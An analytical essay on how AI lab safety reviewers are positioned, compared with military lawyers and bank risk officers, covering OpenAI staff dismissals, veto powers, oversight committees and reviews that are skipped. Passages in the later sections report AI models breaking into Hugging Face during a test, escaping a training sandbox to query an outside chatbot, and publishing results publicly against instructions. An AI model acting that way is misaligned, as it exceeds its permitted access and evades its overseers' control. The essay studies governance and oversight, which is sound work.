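The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the third, Jasmine Wang, as a programme manager.

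OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with METR. It has not published the details.

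The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said that the head of safety told him he had lost the company's trust, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given, verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

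Wang's case was about an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the company had given Wang access to the inbox for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to remove that access when she asked. They write that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

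Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has good reason to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and safety staff hold some of the most sensitive ones. A company could also easily use a confidentiality rule against someone who had become inconvenient, because a reviewer who works closely with outsiders is always close to breaking it. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.

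An independent hierarchy would have helped both sides. A senior person outside the safety staff's own management could have seen the evidence, heard the three reply, and told their colleagues whether the dismissals were fair. A lawyer accused of misconduct before a state bar gets the charges in writing and a chance to answer them. Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing, and in their letter the three complain of rumours about a board-level memo that nobody had raised with them before they left. They sent the letter to a board committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, but only after they had lost their jobs.

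The three also say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, though they have an interest in saying so. In an internal memo described in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. But the dismissals could silence people even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. A colleague who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to talk to METR less.

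One of those recommendations offers a way round the trade-off between closeness and independence. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. An evaluator who works inside the lab but is paid and promoted by another organisation is more like a judge advocate than the lab's own staff are, and doesn't depend on the lab's share price. But the lab can withdraw the access, much as the Gulf War planner got rid of a lawyer without ending the lawyer's career. An evaluator who wants to come back next year therefore has a reason to fit in.

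### Risk officers at banks

Banks offer a better test than interviews and disputed dismissals, which can't show whether a reviewer's position in an organisation affects how much harm the organisation does. Banks employ risk officers to restrain profitable but dangerous bets, and a crisis later reveals which banks were holding the bad ones.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score took account of whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether any of the committee's members had banking experience.

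Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Across the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

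Cautious banks might both respect their risk officers and avoid dangerous mortgages, in which case promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would change little. Ellul and Yerramilli partly address this by using earlier scores to predict later risk and by allowing for lasting differences between banks. But a new chief executive who disliked risk could promote the risk officer and sell the mortgages at the same time, and it would be hard to tell from the study whether the promotion had reduced the bank's risk.

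Most of the score also measures risk managers' standing within the bank rather than their separation from the business. A chief risk officer who is one of the five best-paid executives is a powerful insider who probably owns many of the bank's shares. So the results support giving a reviewer high rank and a strong board committee more clearly than they support separating the reviewer from the business. If the same holds for AI labs, whether the head of safety ranks as high as the people who want to launch could matter more than whether safety and research share a vice-president.

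Nobody could repeat the study on AI labs at present. Only about a dozen labs have published safety frameworks, and a lab can take a grave risk for years without a loss appearing in the data. Ellul and Yerramilli also relied on documents that listed banks must file, and several leading labs have been private companies. If OpenAI lists its shares, it will have to publish what its best-paid executives earn, and anyone will be able to check whether the head of safety is among them.

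## Veto power: who can say no, and who can overrule them

A head of safety could be one of the best-paid people at an AI lab and still have no formal power to stop a release. High rank makes executives more likely to listen to an objection, but if they still disagree, the outcome depends on who has the authority to make the final decision.

### Four ways to say no

Suppose the lawyer decides that bombing the warehouse beside the market at noon would be unlawful, and the commander disagrees.

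If the lawyer can only give advice, the commander may bomb the warehouse anyway. The lawyer can put the objection in writing or take it to a senior lawyer, but the strike goes ahead unless someone with authority stops it.

If the army requires the lawyer's sign-off, the strike can't happen until the lawyer approves it, so even an unanswered request stops it. This makes it hard for a commander to avoid asking, but it also means that a lawyer who is slow to answer holds up as many strikes as one who refuses.

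With a binding refusal, a strike goes ahead unless the lawyer objects, and the commander must obey an objection. The lawyer can therefore stop a strike only if they hear about it.

An army can also bar the commander from proceeding alone but let him ask a named general to overrule the lawyer's refusal. The general then becomes responsible for the decision, and investigators will know whom to question if it goes wrong. The lawyer's power depends on how often the general upholds the refusals. If the general overrules 95 out of 100, the lawyer does little more than give advice and put objections on record.

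Formal power can differ a lot from real power. A commander may follow a lawyer's non-binding advice because ignoring it would look terrible at a court-martial, while a lawyer with a veto may never dare to use it.

### Advice and paddles in the American system

American military lawyers advise commanders, who make the final decision and can lawfully reject even a clear objection. Craig Jones describes a case involving a convoy in Afghanistan in which the people running the operation ignored clear legal advice. If the lawyer had been able to issue a binding refusal, they would have had to obey it or openly break the rules. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and cases in which commanders follow advice they dislike are less likely to be reported.

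American forces do use stronger kinds of refusal, but these often take the form of rules. For example, if the estimate of civilian deaths from a strike is above a set cut-off, the commander can't approve the strike alone, though a named superior may still allow it. The lawyer can't block the strike but can point out that the estimate is above the cut-off.

The Baghdad task force that voted with table tennis paddles came close to requiring sign-offs, since a single red paddle could hold up a strike. Although the commander still had formal authority and could presumably have dropped the paddles, an adviser with a red paddle had something very like a veto while the practice lasted.

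A system like this can stop many more bad strikes than any one of its members would. Suppose five people hold paddles and each would show red for 20% of the strikes that should not happen. If their mistakes are independent, all five will show green for 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the bad strikes, so together they stop about 67%. But if they are all watching the same drone video and make the same mistakes, such as taking a farmer for a fighter, the five stop hardly more than one would.

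False alarms add up in the same way. If each person also vetoes 2% of good strikes, five people deciding independently will block almost 10% of them. If the target is a rocket crew about to fire, blocking the strike could get people killed, which is presumably one reason armies don't give everyone in the room a veto.

### Is Israeli legal advice binding?

People often describe the advice of Israeli military lawyers as binding. If it is, Israel should be a good place to see what a legal veto achieves.

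The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Israeli Lawyers Vet Bombing Targets* relays a talk that an Israeli military lawyer gave to visiting lawyers from four countries. According to this account, lawyers must approve every target, except when ground troops under direct attack need immediate air support, and they report only to other military lawyers, so commanders can't pressure them. Taken literally, this is a strong form of veto power, because the required approval comes from people in an independent hierarchy.

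Articles of War's *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023) is less definite about whether lawyers can veto a strike. Its writer, Colonel John Merriam, a US Army lawyer, had earlier visited Israeli headquarters with the legal scholar Michael Schmitt at the Israeli military's invitation. In Merriam's account, planners propose a target and lawyers from the military's International Law Department review it, joined during fighting by other specialists, including reservists. They determine whether the target is a military objective, identify possible problems with proportionality, and "provide input" on the other rules. Merriam thinks highly of these lawyers, but he calls them advisers and never says that a commander has to obey them.

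In the case of the empty washing lines, Daniel Reisner did not claim a veto either. He told the officers that the decision was theirs.

These accounts could all be accurate if Israeli lawyers have the final say on what the law means and commanders have the final say on the judgments it leaves open. A lawyer might then be able to forbid an attack on a working hospital. But whether eight civilian deaths are excessive depends partly on how much the attack would help the war effort, and Merriam describes that weighing as the commander's job. If so, lawyers would have strong power to stop strikes on prohibited targets, but much less power to stop strikes on lawful targets that kill too many civilians.

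### Gaza after October 2023

In December 2024 the New York Times reported that the Israeli military had issued an order on 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack, allowing mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk up to five, and the limit rarely reached ten. The newspaper also found that on a few occasions senior commanders approved strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that each would endanger more than 100 civilians.

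The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call had published similar figures in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to their sources, in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. For a senior commander it sometimes accepted more than 100.

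The Israeli military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had followed the law. Its defenders point to the phone calls and leaflets that warned residents to leave. The Volokh Conspiracy attributes much of the destruction to Hamas's tunnels, because the army had to destroy buildings to reach the tunnels underneath. It also says Israel's rules of engagement are stricter than NATO's, which is hard to reconcile with an allowance of 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter.

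A more legal defence is that the military advantage had grown. The law of proportionality tolerates more civilian harm when an attack brings a greater military advantage. Merriam, writing in the first weeks of the war, expected Israel to place an extremely high value on destroying rocket launchers and on targets that would help it recover hostages. He was careful not to judge any particular strike. His argument fits a rocket launcher better than a junior fighter at home with his family, and critics object that a standing allowance of 15 or 20 deaths encourages officers to stop asking what each killing would achieve.

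None of these sources is ideal. The lawyer who gave the talk was describing his own side's system to guests, and the intelligence officers spoke anonymously. Merriam's visit took place years before the war.

Even so, the case shows how a veto can stay in place but stop fewer strikes. Suppose planners propose four strikes, which they expect to kill 3, 8, 15 and 40 civilians. A mid-ranking officer can approve only one of them if the limit is five expected deaths, but three if it is 20. A lawyer should still ask whether 15 deaths would be excessive for the target. But a lawyer who accepts the new limit as a reasonable guide will clear strikes that would have gone to a more senior officer a week earlier, even if the lawyer is as independent and careful as before.

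Which attacks a lawyer would veto also depends on the legal definition of a target. Israel treats every member of Hamas's armed wing as open to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross would limit this to members with a continuous combat role, a view that the United States also rejects. So an Israeli lawyer could clear an attack on a cook in the armed wing that a lawyer with the same veto power would have to refuse under the Red Cross's definition.

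The death toll does not prove that the lawyers' veto was worthless, or that they never had one, because they may have refused many strikes that would have been even worse. To find out, a researcher would need a record of the strikes that lawyers refused and of what commanders did next.

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise on whether to release a model. Under the company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find that the safeguards aren't good enough. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

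The framework also allows leadership to decide without the group taking part, so the group can't "filibuster" (the framework's term). It can't delay a release by refusing to meet or by asking for one more test, which makes its position weaker than a required sign-off.

Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. If a member displeases the chief executive, leadership can let their term expire within a year instead of firing them.

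The group does decide some things itself. It settles whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and it can order deeper testing. According to a Japanese news report on the company's latest safety rules, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the group decides if people disagree. A chief executive may find it harder to release a model against the group's advice if the group has already put the bad test results in writing, especially since employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation.

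Under the framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. This rule isn't automatic, because somebody has to decide that the model has reached that level. Test results inform that decision but don't settle it, and the group's recommendations go to leadership. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work because its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, but it didn't say who had made the decision, as TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out.

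The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the advocacy organisation grades AI labs, urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the advisory group. That would make the group's objections binding, but it would not change who appoints its members.

### The committee that can overrule the chief executive

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a binding veto. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that the committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to Delaware News (2025).

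Unlike a judge advocate, who needs to cite a law, the committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. It could stop a model that had passed every test if its members thought the tests were bad.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the for-profit company. Fortune (2025) reported that he can attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer and see the information it gets about safety decisions. But Bret Taylor chairs both boards, so the same person leads the board whose committee can halt a release and the board of the company that wants to sell the product.

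The nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). When the company makes decisions about safety and security, it is supposed to consider only its mission, not profit. On paper, the nonprofit has a much stronger position than any military lawyer in the American system, because a lawyer can't replace the general they advise.

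The committee's weakness is that it has to step in to stop a release. Delaware's announcement describes a power to halt releases, not a rule that the committee must approve them first. If its members are busy, or if the company tells them about a problem in one paragraph of a long report, the model comes out. The committee had only four members at the time of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. The interview describes the committee as having "real teeth" but raises doubts about whether its members have the will to use them. Kolter has since testified that the committee had delayed releases, so the power isn't purely theoretical.

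Appointments may matter more here than any further change to the rules. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, has joined the nonprofit's board. Taylor, who announced the appointment for the OpenAI Foundation, said Christiano would strengthen the committee's work. Someone who has spent years studying how AI systems might deceive their developers is more likely to notice a weak test than a director who has to rely on the company's summary.

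European law has added another board. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, makes the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing risk for EU purposes. Because OpenAI owns the subsidiary, these directors are unlikely to defy OpenAI often.

### Stopping a training run

Reviewers usually have days or weeks to assess a release, but they may have only minutes to respond when a model misbehaves in training, which is too little time for a committee of directors to help much.

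*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a different power for these cases. Automated monitors watch what models do during training and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

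This reverses the usual burden of proof. A reviewer normally has to show that a strike or a release is dangerous in order to stop it, but here doubt is enough for a pause. The company can accept this because a pause is easy to undo. A false alarm loses it some hours of computing time, whereas a cancelled release could lose it customers. Organisations are probably more willing to give reviewers a real veto when they lose little by its use.

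"Expected to pause" is still weaker than "must pause", and a pause depends on the teams acting. In September 2026 a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Perhaps the 30-minute rule didn't apply because the alert wasn't of the highest priority. If the rule did apply, the staff had the power to stop the run and were slow to use it.

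OpenAI has also built a central switch, called the Control Room, that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher who wrote the program never included a way to stop it, but someone still has to give the order.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must now pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, which is closer to a required sign-off than anything in the 2025 framework. The board committee oversees the decisions, and the Safety Advisory Group "may check" them, so there may be some that the group never sees. OpenAI had also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement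 learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. That requirement would constrain developers only if someone could read the documents and say they were inadequate.

### Anthropic and the other labs

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to train further or release. If they chose to go ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.

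If both people really have to agree, the officer has a veto, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. How much that veto matters depends on who holds it. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. Someone that senior can stand up to a chief executive and understands the models better than almost any outsider. But Kaplan had also helped build the company and its models, so he had as much reason as anyone to want them released.

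The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The duty to inform the trustees did not give them a vote on each model. They could choose directors who might replace a reckless chief executive, but that takes far longer than a release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust therefore has a good deal of influence over what kind of people run the company but very little over their day-to-day decisions.

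Anthropic has since revised its policy, and the Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 for retreating from earlier commitments to pause. Weaker commitments leave more to the decision-maker's judgment, so it matters more who decides and who can overrule them.

The other labs' 2025 frameworks gave less detail about individual powers. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version sent plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to councils of Google employees for review and approval. Meta described an assessment involving experts and company leaders from several disciplines. xAI intended to assign each major risk to a "risk owner", a member of staff responsible for reducing it, but that responsibility doesn't by itself give someone the power to stop a release.

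At all five companies, most of the people who review a model work for the company that wants to release it. The main exceptions are OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust, and neither is closely involved in the daily work.

### Would a veto go to the wrong person?

The obvious reform is to give safety reviewers a veto. One objection is that a veto changes who gets the job. Executives can put up with an awkward adviser because they can ignore the advice, but they will be much more careful about appointing someone who can stop a launch.

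Creating a veto can make a lab less safe if the leaders give it to someone agreeable. Suppose an independent-minded adviser without a veto spots 80% of serious problems and persuades the leaders to stop in half of those cases, so 40% of the problems are stopped. If the lab then creates a veto and the leaders give it to someone who spots, or chooses to see, only 30% of serious problems, at most 30% will be stopped.

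The result depends heavily on the numbers, which are invented, so it helps to vary them.

| Reviewer | Serious problems spotted | Share of those stopped | Serious problems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent adviser | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Independent adviser whom leaders rarely heed | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Independent reviewer with a veto | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Compliant adviser | 30% | 50% | 15% |
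| Compliant reviewer with a veto | 30% | 100% | 30% |

In this example, a veto always helps if the same person keeps the job. It raises the share of problems stopped from 40% to 80% for the independent reviewer and from 15% to 30% for the compliant one. The objection works only if the veto itself causes the leaders to appoint someone who would stop less than the 40% that the independent reviewer stops without a veto.

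Leaders may choose compliant reviewers even when those reviewers have no veto. Hegseth removed lawyers who could only advise, and OpenAI's leadership appoints every member of a group that it can overrule. If leaders will pick compliant people either way, the fair comparison is between 15% and 30%, and the veto is worth having. The objection is stronger at a lab that has stubborn advisers and leaders who often listen to them, because that lab would be worse off if a veto led its leaders to appoint docile reviewers. But leaders at such a lab also seem least likely to respond that way.

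The best solution is to have someone else appoint the reviewer. Israeli lawyers who report only to other lawyers have some of this protection, as does a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. But a separately appointed reviewer can still be timid, which is the worry about OpenAI's committee. If a committee spots 80% of serious problems but halts the release in only a third of those cases, it stops about 27% of them, slightly fewer than the compliant reviewer who uses the veto every time.

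Letting a named superior override a reviewer's refusal may be a reasonable compromise. Leaders who can overrule a reviewer have less reason to appoint one who is unlikely to object. If they have to sign a written explanation that the board will read, they may overrule only a quarter of refusals, and an independent reviewer would then stop 60% of serious problems. This depends on the board caring about what it reads.

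Leaders who can't choose the reviewer or overrule a refusal can still hide proposals from the reviewer. Officials kept State Department lawyers out of the mining of Nicaragua's harbours even though the lawyers could only advise, and would have had a stronger reason to exclude them if they had held a veto. A reviewer with a veto who can spot 80% of serious problems but sees only half of the proposals stops only 40% of those problems.

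## Decisions that skip review

A lawyer with a veto can't stop a strike that nobody mentions to them. The officials who mined Nicaragua's harbours hid their plan from the lawyers, but a decision can also miss review without anyone hiding it. Many organisations exempt urgent, minor or internal decisions. If people use these exemptions often enough, the reviewer may see only a small part of what the organisation does, even if they review that part very well.

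### The Baghuz strike

In March 2019 Islamic State fighters were defending the group's last territory in Syria, near the town of Baghuz, with thousands of family members among them. On 18 March an American F-15 bombed a crowd beside the Euphrates. About 70 people died, most of them civilians, according to Forst. A special operations unit had called in the strike as self-defence, which allowed it to bypass the slower review designed to limit civilian harm.

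Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021) reprints the military's account with critical notes. In that account, as many as 200 fighters attacked America's local partners, the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), at about 4 a.m. and caused more than 30 casualties. After six hours, many of the American aircraft had used up their weapons and left. SDF troops at a position in danger of being overrun asked for air support and reported that the area was clear of civilians. The unit's one drone there had a standard-definition camera, and its crew couldn't make out any civilians. The unit didn't know that a second drone with a much better camera was overhead.

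Staff at the air operations centre in Qatar were watching the second drone's video. Within minutes of the strike, an intelligence officer called over an Air Force lawyer, who told the crews to preserve the evidence and reported a possible war crime. The base had moved its lawyers' bedrooms closer to the operations floor, but the unit had approved this strike elsewhere. The lawyer later questioned whether the unit's claim of self-defence had "intentionally and systematically circumvented the deliberate strike process".

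The death toll is still disputed. Military investigators counted at least 16 fighters and four civilians killed. They couldn't classify more than 60 other casualties, because the video showed several armed women and at least one armed child among unarmed people. Central Command thought most of the dead were probably combatants, but gave no evidence for this in its statement. Eugene Tate, who examined the footage for the Pentagon's inspector general, remembered seeing about two people with weapons and a large group of women and children huddled away from the fighting.

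### Reviewing the strike afterwards

The unit assessed its own strike and concluded that it was lawful and needed no further investigation. A formal military investigation also found that the strike was legitimate self-defence, but recommended that similar strikes use high-definition video and be coordinated with any other surveillance aircraft in the area. The military adopted both recommendations. Just Security points out that if these precautions were feasible after Baghuz, they were probably feasible before it, and the law requires feasible precautions. This is a strong criticism of the procedures, but a weaker one of a commander who had been told that no civilians were there.

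Headquarters in Baghdad should then have reviewed the findings and closed the case. It didn't, and Central Command didn't remind it. The case stayed open for more than two years, so the strike never appeared in the annual reports to Congress on civilian casualties. The exception had already let the strike go ahead without review, and this lapse, which a spokesman called "an administrative oversight", removed much of the later check as well.

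The New York Times reported on the strike in November 2021, and the defense secretary ordered a new review under General Michael Garrett. His summary, US Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022), found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement. It found that the commander had repeatedly received confirmation that there were no civilians in the strike areas and, through no fault of his own, had relied on data that was not fully accurate. Garrett also found late and missing paperwork at several levels of command, but no attempt to conceal anything. VOA reported that the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2022) called the review flawed and noted that the Pentagon had published only a summary.

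Garrett may well be right about that commander. Garrett had 20 people and 29 hours of video to draw on, and the law judges commanders on what they knew at the time. But his summary covers only the strikes of 18 March. The lawyer had also raised a possible pattern, and a lawful strike on one morning doesn't show whether the unit was claiming self-defence too often.

### How many strikes took the short route

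Forst reports that by late 2018, more than 70% of the airstrikes the unit called in were claimed as self-defence. Such a claim removed a specific layer of review. In the wider campaign against the Islamic State, about 85% of targets were dynamic, according to Jones's Lieber Institute article. A lawyer can still take part in a dynamic strike, as happened in the Baghdad task force, so the 85% is not the share that went without legal advice.

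Jones found that forward units may have no lawyer, and that a lawyer covering several operations at once has to choose between them. Even when a lawyer takes part in an urgent strike, the advice is often limited. Lawyers told Jones they trusted the facts about planned targets but often had serious gaps in what they knew about urgent ones. He also cites a Human Rights Watch investigation that found time-sensitive strikes tend to cause more civilian casualties than planned ones.

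Exceptions to review can therefore cause more than their share of the harm. Suppose that 70 of every 100 strikes skip review and that each kills, on average, twice as many civilians as a reviewed strike. The unreviewed strikes then cause 140 of every 170 civilian deaths, or 82%. Even a perfect lawyer who saw only the other 30 strikes could not prevent any of those 140 deaths. The factor of two is invented, but any factor above one would make the unreviewed strikes' share of deaths larger than their share of strikes.

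### Why the exception exists, and how it grows

Troops under fire can't wait for a target to be reviewed. If fighters are about to overrun a position, an hour-long review protects nobody, because the soldiers will be dead and the fighters gone before it ends. Even the Israeli system, whose lawyers are said to approve every target, makes an exception for ground troops under direct attack. Lawyers can also do some of the work in advance by training commanders and drafting the rules on self-defence.

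This is a good reason to have an exception, and by the military's account Baghuz fits it, because a position was close to falling after six hours of fighting. But the officer who wants a strike usually also decides whether the exception applies.

Suppose a unit can get a planned strike approved in two days, after several rounds of questions, or a self-defence strike in ten minutes. At first its officers use the fast route when someone is shooting at their partners. Later they use it when someone was shooting an hour ago, and then when armed men are moving towards a friendly position and might shoot. The partners learn what to say to get air support. If nobody reviews the claims afterwards, the officers aren't told that they have gone too far, and their replacements learn the fast route as normal practice. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In Hodges's account, officers in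 Iraq in 2003 and 2004 read the self-defence exception creatively, which suggests that the habit was at least 15 years old by the time of Baghuz.

The 70% figure also has an innocent explanation. By late 2018 the Islamic State was cornered and the unit's partners were fighting at close range, so true emergencies may have become more common. This explanation would look weak if the strike logs showed that many "urgent" strikes took place an hour or more after the request, or that similar units in the same battle claimed self-defence much less often.

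### Deadlines that companies set themselves

An AI lab preparing to release a model is rarely in the position of troops under fire. It may lose customers to a rival if it waits, but it normally chooses the launch date and can move it. (An urgent fix for a dangerous flaw is different, and there a slow review could do real harm.)

The best-known case of hurried testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The tests were done in a week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

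OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible told the newspaper that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but admitted that the schedule was tight and said the company was rethinking its approach. In August OpenAI published its results, with the model rated "medium" risk, a level at which its policy then allowed release.

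So GPT-4o did not skip review, and a week may be enough if most of the tests are automated. It matters more whether a bad result on the last day could have delayed the launch. The party invitations suggest that managers didn't expect a bad result, although the company could still have cancelled the party. Outsiders had to wait almost three months after the launch for the full results.

### Tests and updates that seemed too small

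A joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board was supposed to review powerful new models before either company made them available to users. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had used any OpenAI model, then corrected itself and said that a small test had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

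This is a better example of a missed review than GPT-4o, because Microsoft confirmed it. Microsoft's defence was partly that the trial was small. That limits the harm, but the users in India were members of the public, and approval after a test can't protect people who have already taken part. Microsoft's first denial also suggests that even its spokesman couldn't easily find out which model the company had used.

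Updates raise a similar problem, since a lab that changes its models every few weeks can't repeat every test each time. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. It may still have been tested, but without a report outsiders couldn't check. Later that month an update to GPT-4o made the model so eager to flatter users that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days. Some of the company's expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but the numerical results looked good and OpenAI went ahead. It later said it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

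Small updates can also add up. If a lab does a full review only when a model is at least 10% better than the previous version, ten successive updates of 4% each will all skip it, even though the last version is 48% better than the model the lab originally reviewed. The lab would catch this if it compared each update with the last version that had a full review.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* seems to make that safer comparison for the risk reports that European law requires. The company decides at least every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It needn't update a report if capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. The one-month rule saves staff from rewriting a report that will soon be obsolete, but it works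 only if the new model arrives on time. The company also "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, which leaves much to its discretion.

### Models that only staff use

Review before release does not cover what a lab does with a model beforehand. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a review triggered by release would never have examined it.

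Labs also use models in research on a scale that customers rarely see. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Its reasons for strict controls during research include this scale, the models' unfinished safety training, and the large number of actions they take that no person checks individually.

The rules have been slow to cover companies' internal use of models before release. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a "High" model needed safeguards before employees could use it only if their use counted as deployment. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework addresses the risk that models get round human oversight, both in models the company has released and "in some cases" in models used internally. That wording follows California's law, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use,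 including the risk that models get round oversight.

OpenAI's main argument for letting staff use a model early is that use reveals problems that tests miss. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company gave some staff limited, monitored access and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not caught. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored access. If OpenAI had skipped the internal stage, it might have found the same problems once millions of customers were using the model.

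But the consequences of "internal" use did not stay inside the company. In one evaluation of a model whose access OpenAI had deliberately limited, staff told the model to post its results only on an internal messaging system, and it also published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. This leak did little harm, but a leak of dangerous information would have been just as hard to reverse.

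### OpenAI's two gates

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out two safety reviews, each covering both the model and its safeguards. The first comes before a model moves from research, where staff train and test it in isolation from the internet, to staff use. The second comes before release. OpenAI wrote these rules after the Hugging Face attack and the pauses in training that followed.

The first gate is the most relevant to internal use, which release review used to miss. Once staff can use a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before then, 日本時事新聞 reports, staff must test whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and others replay records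 of real work by the company's coding assistant. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public, and monitors everything the model does.

The second gate adds broader safety tests and a published report. For the most capable models, outsiders also run tests, and staff re-examine the alerts that the model set off during internal use. Failures during employees' use therefore become evidence about whether to release the model. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the model.

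These rules close a gap, but neither gate comes before research, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was still in research. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring at that stage. Its proposal to require safety documents during training would add an earlier check, though the company called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them.

The gates are also only weeks old. A good early sign would be a model that stayed in research longer than its developers wanted. If staff start calling ordinary work "research" to avoid the first gate, or managers grant waivers whenever a team is in a hurry, decisions at OpenAI will skip review much as self-defence strikes do.

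### What other labs do before staff use a model

METR lists the timing of tests among the common elements of labs' safety policies and gives "before deployment" as one example. As with OpenAI's older framework, a rule like that protects staff and internal systems only if "deployment" includes internal use.

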